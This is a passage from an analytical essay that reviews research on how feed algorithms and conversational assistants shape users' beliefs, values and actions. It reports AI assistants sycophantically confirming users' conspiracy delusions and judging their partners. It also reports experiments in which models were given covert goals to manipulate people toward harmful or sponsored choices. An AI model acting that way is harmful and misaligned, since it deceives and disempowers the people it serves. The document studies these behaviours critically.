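Their explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). At the end of the experiment, the browser extension also recorded what these participants would have seen on the chronological feed. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common there than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who went back to the chronological feed would therefore have kept seeing accounts they had found through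 the algorithm. Among people who started on the algorithm, switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

The raw averages also fit this explanation. Among people who used the chronological feed throughout, 19.6% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable. The share was higher, and fairly similar, in the three groups that had spent time on the algorithmic feed: 25.2% among those who switched to it, 23.4% among those who used it throughout and 22.4% among those who left it.

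But the claim that the algorithm's effects last relies on comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have led some people to choose the chronological feed and also made them react differently to the algorithm. Moving the same people onto the algorithm and then off it would be a better test.

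### The Meta experiments

The asymmetry may help explain an earlier, much-discussed null result. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in and paid for the research, but the academics had the final say over what they published.

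The change greatly affected what people saw and did. According to the research team's press release, in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the algorithm group. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content. Yet the change didn't significantly affect people's positions on issues, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

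Both studies found that removing the algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes, and neither found any change in affective polarisation. The experiment on X also tested what happens when people start using the algorithm, and it did find effects in that case. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which pages and groups people joined, a chronological feed would still have shown them posts from those sources.

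That can't be the whole explanation, because the chronological feed on Facebook changed what people saw without changing their attitudes. The platforms also differ. In 2023 X's algorithm favoured one political side, whereas a feed that amplified both sides might push different users in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. People may also have had firmer opinions about the issues in a presidential campaign than about the news in an ordinary summer. The existing experiments can't separate these explanations.

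Affective polarisation can also change. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), who used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. This did change how people felt about the other party, perhaps because the experiment targeted those posts directly.

All these experiments also miss any effect that ranking has on everyone at once. If an algorithm promotes angry posts, people will probably write more of them, and those posts will reach chronological feeds as well. Switching a few thousand people to another feed doesn't change what everyone else writes.

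### Staying longer than one wants to

A feed can also serve people badly without changing their attitudes, if it is designed to infer what they want only from what they consume. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may have loved the chips, or she may be hoping the host will move the bowl away. A kind host who goes only by what she ate will refill it in either case.

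Kleinberg and his co-authors' model splits a user into an impulsive system 1 and a thoughtful system 2, and treats system 2's preferences as the ones that count. The user sees one item after another. While system 2 is interested, each item gives it an average value v, but the user gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the user would like to leave, but with probability p each item appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. They call p the content's "moreishness".

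The average session length, in items, is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p). The first term covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. The user's average benefit from a session is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). If this is negative, she stays away from the platform.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. With no moreishness, she looks at 10 items on average and gains 10 units of benefit. The platform can then double the length of her sessions in either of these ways:

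| Change to the content | Average session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 items | 10 |
| It holds system 2's interest for longer (q rises to 0.95) | 20 items | 20 |
| It becomes more moreish (p rises from 0 to about 0.91) | 20 items | 0 |

A company that measures only session length can't tell these changes apart. If it can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit, because sessions keep getting longer until the visit is no longer worth making. If the company goes slightly further, the user quits, and its data show engagement rising steadily and then suddenly stopping.

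Content that is more moreish may also be more enjoyable, in which case a moderate amount can benefit the user even though too much doesn't. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make users happy, so the problem they describe doesn't depend on greed.

In this model, the user's preferences stay the same but she fails to act on them, whereas in Bob's case the system gained by changing what he wanted. The model can't show how common this is. It also assumes that system 2 is right about what is good for her, though a user who thinks she ought to be reading serious articles will sometimes be mistaken.

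### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter also covered stated preferences. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they answered questions about the emotions in it, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

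The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), were more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24), and made readers feel worse about that side (by 0.17). Overall, users still rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological one (by 0.06). They rated it lower only for political tweets (by 0.18).

This gap is narrower than critics of engagement ranking often suggest. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer, and users seem to have been mildly happy with its choices on most subjects. The political tweets are more like the chips, though even for them the comparison is loose, because someone can want to see each of twenty tweets and still regret the hour she spent on them.

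Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own group, but about as much towards the other group. The feed drew on only about twenty tweets per user, so it could hardly have included many civil posts from opponents, and a platform with millions of posts might do better. But a company that used surveys or feed controls to give people what they asked for could still show them less disagreement.

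### Video recommendations

Experiments give little support to the strongest claims about radicalisation, which concern video platforms. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the last video and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

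The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than under balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose a share 12 points lower. Their opinions hardly changed. The few significant effects came from one of the experiments on the minimum wage, and the largest was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a series of videos, and making the videos increasingly extreme didn't substantially change attitudes either.

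The experiments could have detected persuasion, because the choice of first video did affect the opinions of moderates. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of vulnerable people. Ana's feed took months to fill up with food videos, and a study like this would not have detected what happened to her in any half hour.

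*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like video platform in India, which replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged. Over a month, the random feed led people to see 27% fewer posts attacking India's Muslim minority and to spend 35% less time on the platform. The drop in use suggests why companies are unlikely to make this change voluntarily.

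Users shared fewer of these hateful posts in total but were 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Those who had previously seen the most hateful content used the platform less, sought out posts the feed no longer showed them, and reported spending more time on other apps. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes did not differ between the two groups, and Kalra could rule out changes of 5 percentage points or more. She concludes that people's existing tastes explain most of what they do online.

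That conclusion fits the month she studied, but her experiment is weaker evidence of where the tastes came from. Her users had already been on the personalised feed, so like the Meta experiment, hers mainly tested what happens when a company takes personalisation away. Users with a taste for hateful posts would probably have gone looking for them when the feed stopped supplying them, whether the feed had helped to form that taste over several years or they had brought it with them.

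### Whether recommendations narrow what people consume

Outside politics, the usual worry is that recommenders narrow people's tastes or push everyone towards the same hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of improving Netflix's recommender in a 60-day experiment with 8.5 million subscribers in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix introduced it. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

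The improved recommender moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. The least popular half gained almost nothing, probably because too few people watch those titles for the system to predict who would like them. A standard measure of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people played. Subscribers also watched slightly more, and the number of different titles each played rose by 1.2%.

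This is good evidence that better recommendations don't always concentrate viewing on a few hits. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) also supports this, estimating from a model of Netflix viewing that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and hardly make consumption more diverse.

Both results are compatible with individual viewers seeing a narrower range. If one person is shown mostly cookery and another mostly chess, each sees a smaller range, while viewing across the platform becomes more spread out. The rise in the number of different titles per subscriber is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, but a larger set of titles can still be less varied. The Netflix experiment also compared a recommender with a slightly older version of itself, so it doesn't show what people would have watched without a recommender.

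A change in viewing also does not necessarily mean a change in taste. Someone may watch more documentaries because the system recommends ones that suit her existing taste, or because its recommendations have led her to like them. Researchers could distinguish the two by removing the recommendations after a year and seeing what people looked for on their own. Data on the accounts people followed on X provide some evidence of this kind, since following someone is a choice about what to see in future. But those data cover seven weeks and only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed.

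### Changed attitudes and authentic ones

Two people in the X experiment could have come to think less of Zelensky in different ways and still given identical survey answers. One might have read a detailed criticism of his government, checked some of it and changed her mind. The other might have scrolled past forty jokes about him and come to share their contempt, and she would be embarrassed to learn that this was the reason. By Christman's test, only the second person's attitude isn't her own, because she would have resisted it if she had noticed how it was forming.

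Researchers could better assess whether changes in attitude are authentic by showing participants which accounts they had started following under the algorithm and how their answers had changed, then asking whether they stood by both. The wording of the question would affect the replies, but they would still be better evidence about authenticity than the size of the shift, which does not indicate whether a person had good reasons for changing.

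Null results also need careful interpretation. If a feed formed a person's opinions years ago, they may not change when researchers switch it off, whether or not she would endorse how they were formed. And the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would report the same preferences before and after an evening of watching clips, even though she spent most of it watching when she didn't want to.

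## How conversational assistants affect judgement and choice

A conversational assistant can answer a user's questions, judge their partner and write the message that ends the relationship. The fullest evidence of how such help affects people in ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from about a week in December 2025.

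### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions are at odds with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. She might know the facts but give in to the assistant's view that economic needs come first, although that isn't what she values. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but run short of time and submit an assistant-drafted comment that misstates her position.

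This definition covers accuracy of belief as well as authenticity, since a person can be true to her values while badly misinformed. Someone who weighs the evidence carefully but reaches a false conclusion counts as disempowered to that extent, even though the belief is her own, while someone who repeats a true claim without thinking does not.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she does next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare it with a visit to a doctor, which has this potential even if the doctor serves the patient well, because the doctor controls her access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message she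 had sent or acting on a false belief.

### What the conversations contained

A small Claude model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those where users had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each axis. On the value axis, for example, a conversation is rated moderate if the user regularly asks the assistant to judge right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically delegates moral judgement to it. Software then grouped summaries of the conversations so researchers could describe patterns without reading anyone's messages.

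The table combines approximate rates from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| What the assistant could distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

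The potential varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one axis, as did about 5% each of those about health and those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Anthropic's summary shows somewhat higher rates, including about 9.5% for relationships, so these figures are best treated as rough. The potential was also greater when users were in distress, were emotionally attached to the assistant, depended on it, or treated it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user.

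Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. It counts a mild rating from a person and a moderate rating from the model as agreement, but the rates by subject depend on the distinction between mild and moderate.

Researchers also can't tell from a single transcript whether an answer displaced a user's own values. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative may already have been sure of it for months, or she may ignore the reply. Someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues regard their count of actual cases as a probable minimum. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, with its own models as raters. The researchers published their prompts, so other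 companies can repeat the analysis, and the results don't make Claude look good. But nobody outside the company can recheck the conversations, and other assistants may have quite different rates.

### Approval, and a rise over time

In a separate sample of over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline on all three axes. The share fell below the baseline when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. It stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

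The people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and a rating doesn't show whether the same person would have preferred a different answer. But the pattern held across subjects, so people rating personal conversations more generously than coding ones doesn't explain all of it. The pattern matters because developers train assistants partly on ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were.

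The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The increase took months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The assistant may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so that people rated fewer conversations to complain about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it less likely that the models simply got worse.

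### Changed beliefs

Claude distorted users' beliefs far more often by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected than by inventing things. In one group of severe cases, users took coincidences and technical glitches as proof that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them. Claude emphatically confirmed this, and the users built new suspicions on each confirmation. Some people who adopted false beliefs later sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most expressed no regret. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions linked to AI, cites research in which users tended to keep talking when chatbots endorsed their delusions. This is only a correlation, and people with strong delusions may both talk for longer and draw more agreement from chatbots.

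In ordinary decisions, advice from an assistant seems to have the opposite effect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to most predictions in a survey of experts. The model was sycophantic. It flattered users and offered more considerations on their side than on the other, and making it more sycophantic weakened the effect. But what people learned from the advice outweighed the flattery, and they didn't prefer a more sycophantic version.

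Both findings can be true. If severe distortion of beliefs is possible in one conversation in 1,300, an experiment with 1,500 people might include about one such case, which would hardly change the average result. The users in Sharma and colleagues' worst cases had also sought confirmation, often over dozens of exchanges, whereas the experiment gave everyone a decision to make.

People seem to like an assistant to agree with them when it takes sides on a public controversy. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in Britain spend a few minutes discussing a subject such as higher taxes on the rich with GPT-5, which they had instructed to argue for or against. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their minds more when it disagreed.

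Some of that last difference may be due to regression to the mean. People who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which in this design would look like persuasion by an opposing model. But this can't explain why participants on average moved towards the model's side, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The preference for agreement matters more in daily life, where people can choose their assistant or instruct it. If they choose the assistant they trust most, they may get the one least likely to show them that they are wrong.

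An assistant can also affect opinions that nobody asked it about. In 2023, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

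*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of its influence. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions moved opinion more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift. The researchers think this is because users in effect write the biased view themselves. If so, Christman's test is hard to apply to these opinions. The writers didn't resist the influence, but only because they didn't notice it, and the sentences they had typed felt like their own.

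### Assistants with a hidden goal

Nobody had told Claude to steer its users. Experimenters have tested what happens when an assistant has a hidden aim, as it might if a company sold placement in its recommendations.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people invented problems about shopping or emotional difficulties. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, a shopper looking for a fitness tracker might be offered one within her budget, one with features she didn't need, one with a costly subscription and one that probably didn't exist. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version was meant to help. The manipulative version's instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the person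 to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
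| Emotional problem: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problem: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Giving the assistant a list of tactics didn't raise these rates, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to mislead people this way. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the shopping problems, 13% of participants whose assistant had no list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant had one.

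Persuasion was easy in this setting because the products had no names, the participants had no money at stake, and they could check the assistant's advice only against short descriptions. With the neutral assistant, almost as many people in the shopping problems moved to a harmful option as to the best one. The paper's abstract gives slightly different shopping figures, including 35.8% for harmful moves with this assistant, which would make them more common than moves to the best option. The neutral assistant's advice on emotional problems was clearly better.

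Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments on its own Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a covert goal, such as getting someone to favour a riskier fund. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive or make things up. A comparison group read cards that also argued for one side. Afterwards, participants could commit part of a bonus payment to their choice.

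The model did best on investment, where both versions changed people's minds and got them to stake their bonus more often than the cards did. It did worst on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned towards. The health cards took the form of user reviews, which may have been unusually convincing.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for such techniques, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. Using more of them often made no difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while casting doubt on people's surroundings, such as their sources of information, was associated with more. The results therefore don't show how much of the effect was due to manipulation. Some participants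 may have heard a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy. On Klenk's definition, though, a covert goal is already suspicious, because a model can pursue it whether or not its arguments give the person good reasons.

### Borrowed value judgements

Users often asked Claude to judge other people. Sharma and colleagues found long conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. These users had usually asked for a judgment, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely disputed the answer. Most of these conversations didn't escalate, unlike those about conspiracies, but users came back for a judgment on each new incident.

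Assistants' verdicts on personal conflicts would be more useful if assistants agreed less readily with the person asking. *When the market asks no price* cites a test in which language models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. If two people quarrel and each describes it to an assistant, it may tell each of them that they were right. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. They also increased people's trust in the AI and dependence on it.

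Dependence of this kind may grow because people feel understood, even if the advice doesn't convince them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people were assigned to discuss their relationships and habits for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Those with the sycophantic AI ended up nearly as inclined to seek advice from AI as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, a small effect. Much of this effect was explained by feeling understood, but not by greater certainty. Three weeks is too short to tell whether people go on to see less of their friends.

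It is still normal to ask friends or priests whether one behaved badly, and a good answer can point out something the person had missed. The classification favours assistants that help users clarify their own values, but that can be a poor response to a woman whose husband controls her money and reads her messages. She may need to hear that this is abuse. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come first in a crisis. In other cases, a clear opinion with reasons she can examine may leave a person freer than questions about her feelings. "You must leave" gives her little to examine, and Claude had heard only one side.

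### Delegated action

An assistant can act against a person's beliefs and values on her behalf while leaving them intact. In the Claude conversations, this usually happened when Claude wrote messages for users. Some had it write everything they sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 instances in one group where users sent such messages, often regretting it immediately. A typical comment was "it wasn't me".

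That is close to what happened in Yang's experiment, where most participants who received the wrong letter sent it anyway. In both cases people could have read the text and changed it, but a fluent, ready-to-send draft makes it easy to skip checking, and errors of tone are harder to notice than errors of fact. Readers may also get the wrong idea of the sender, which *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats as a distortion in its own right. If they later meet in person, the sender may not match the impression the messages gave.

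Of the axes, action has the most cases of moderate potential and the fewest of severe potential. It seems that many people let Claude make one significant decision, but very few let it run most of their lives. Anthropic stresses that users ask for this and Claude obliges. That is an important difference from Sabour and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Anthropic decides how Claude responds to a frightened person who asks what to do, and that person may not be choosing very freely.

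### When deference and lost skills matter

Deferring to someone who knows more isn't in itself a loss of autonomy. Sharma and colleagues point out that children properly defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. In their view, deference becomes disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions at odds with the person's values. They treat lost skills the same way. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is no less able to live as she wants, but losing a skill she needed to see her situation accurately, judge it or act on her judgement would disempower her.

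The definition of situational disempowerment seems right about GPS, but it is too permissive elsewhere because it depends on how things turn out and not on what a person can do. Suppose an assistant makes every decision for someone and always chooses as her values require. Her beliefs are accurate and her actions never conflict with her values, so by this definition she isn't situationally disempowered, even if she could no longer choose a meal by herself. Dworkin's later account, which defines autonomy as a capacity, better explains what she has lost. She also couldn't tell if the assistant began to choose badly.

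A more demanding test is whether the person could still notice a mistake and take the task back. A patient who defers to her doctor usually can, since she can ask for reasons or see someone else. Ana could fill her own grocery basket next week, so she has lost little by delegating it. But if she could no longer tell whether she had eaten enough without asking for a number, she would have lost an ability she needs to stay in control of her diet.

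There is little direct evidence of how often assistants erode skills like these. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that learners who thought their AI tutor was sycophantic also reported less self-regulation, more dependence and less autonomy, while those who said it challenged them reported the opposite. These are correlations between self-reports, and learners who already regulate themselves well may be challenged more because they ask harder questions.

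### Gains in agency

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot every day. Participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. They most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. Google funded the study and ran it with a research firm, and most of the authors worked at one of the two.

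There were five kinds of gains: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions. Koh, a parent in Singapore who had known nothing about autism, could now judge whether the clinicians offering to help with a son's care were worth their fees. Charmaine, also in Singapore, believed better emails and preparation had won her more respect from male colleagues and higher pay. Rhonda, an American business owner, said a chatbot had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. (The names are pseudonyms.) If her account is right, the chatbot gave her the outside view that Sheltered Ana lacked.

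People valued these gains enough to tolerate serious errors. Rhonda kept using her chatbot even after it repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains and to use AI for the most sensitive matters. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and was estranged from friends and family, called her chatbot a "big sister" and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner.

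Sharma and colleagues' classifiers might well have flagged Angela's conversations for dependence and for handing decisions about her relationship to the chatbot, yet an interviewer heard that her life had improved. Neither source is enough alone, because the transcript doesn't show what she valued or how things turned out, and the interview doesn't show whether the chatbot described her partner fairly.

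Experiments offer some support for the benefits. Sabour and colleagues' neutral assistant helped people with emotional problems more often than it misled them, and Eder and colleagues cite research in which dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. People can gain agency without feeling better, as someone who leaves a cult may be miserable for a while, but the trials are still a reason not to take the interviews as typical.

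People can also feel more capable without becoming so. Sheilagh, a musician, said that her AI seemed invested in her growth and reminded her of her good qualities. This may have given her the courage to pursue a career, or it may have been flattery, and either would feel like a gain in agency. Travis enjoyed the help with data analysis but caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Lila repeatedly revised work emails with ChatGPT, convinced that anything it wrote would be better than her own attempt. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who were already keen users, so the sample excluded anyone who had tried an assistant, felt worse and given it up.

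The most convincing gains are ones that somebody else could check. Liam couldn't fix his door because he didn't know what one of its parts was called. He sent ChatGPT a photograph and got the door working. Charmaine's pay rose, although it might have risen without AI. Rhonda's estimate that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80% is harder to check, because it is a sincere report of how she felt.

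## Disclosing influence and what disclosure achieves

Many of the people whom assistants influenced in these experiments didn't notice it, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. Influence transparency means telling people that a system is influencing them, toward what, in whose interest and by what means. A company can disclose some of this without the rest. In April, when about half of Ana's feed was about food, the company could have told her any of these things:

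| What the company discloses | What it could have told Ana |
|---|---|
| That influence is present | Software chooses your videos to suit you |
| Its direction | Food videos have gone from almost none of your feed to half of it since January |
| Whose interest it serves | We pick videos that keep you watching, because we sell advertisements |
| Which personal data shaped it | We began showing you these after you finished several workout clips |
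| How it works | We show you what similar people finished, and adjust after every video |

Direction is the hardest of these to disclose for a feed like Ana's, because nobody planned where it was going. The company could still report how the mix of content had changed. A company whose assistant promotes a sponsor's products can disclose direction more easily, because it knows what it wants to sell.

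Explaining a system's output is different from disclosing its influence. "Because you watched a ten-minute workout" may accurately explain why one video appeared, but Ana wouldn't learn from it that her feed was filling up with food or that the company profited when she kept watching. Conversely, a company that runs an assistant can disclose that a hotel chain pays for the assistant's recommendations even if no engineer can explain how the language model arrived at its wording.

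Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, propose a demanding standard for assistants that give advice. The interface should show what outcome the assistant is advocating, whose objective that outcome serves, and how the user's personal information changed the argument.

### Defaults that people know about

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. A 2011 House of Lords report preferred direct disclosure on ethical grounds but accepted less disclosure, partly because full disclosure might make nudges less effective. If disclosure does weaken nudges, governments have to choose between openness and effectiveness.

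In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested the assumption with advance directives, which record what medical treatment people would want if they became too ill to say. Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers completed a hypothetical directive online. Some got a form with answers preset to prolong life and others got one preset to favour comfort, but all could change any answer. The researchers told some people about these defaults beforehand and the others only afterwards, then asked everyone to fill in a second form with no defaults.

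Averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes, 46.9% of people who didn't yet know about the defaults chose comfort when it was the default, and 30.2% did when the default was prolonging life. This gap of 17 percentage points was about 10 points among people warned in advance. Among those who learned about the defaults afterwards, it was still 11 points on the second form. Neither the defaults nor the warning affected people's overall goal for their care, and more than three quarters preferred comfort to a longer life whichever form they got.

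Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the defaults still influenced answers after disclosure, but the warning seems to have reduced their effect by about two-fifths. The remaining effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments. The answers also did not affect anyone's real care.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effect sizes from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, nudges changed behaviour slightly more when people knew about them, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on people's perceptions, reactions and intentions.

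That small advantage is fragile. It disappeared when Bruns and colleagues used only studies that included a group with no nudge. Some corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, while another increased it. Several of the disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, and that request could have increased compliance on its own. The safer conclusion is that disclosure doesn't much weaken the nudges researchers have studied, which cover a narrow range. Of the 117 effects, about 88% concern defaults, 102 come from online studies, and only two come from field studies.

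A default also stays the same after disclosure, and people can usually refuse it with one click. A chatbot can respond to a refusal with another argument, so these results can't simply be applied to assistants.

### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure on a system that does argue back. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A fifth of the books on display were "sponsored". The researchers picked these at random, so they were no better or worse on average than the rest.

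One group used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these groups, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For another, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third chatbot group faced the same persuasion but was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

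Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books it had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering. Participants also chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar, and made that choice again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about.

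| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
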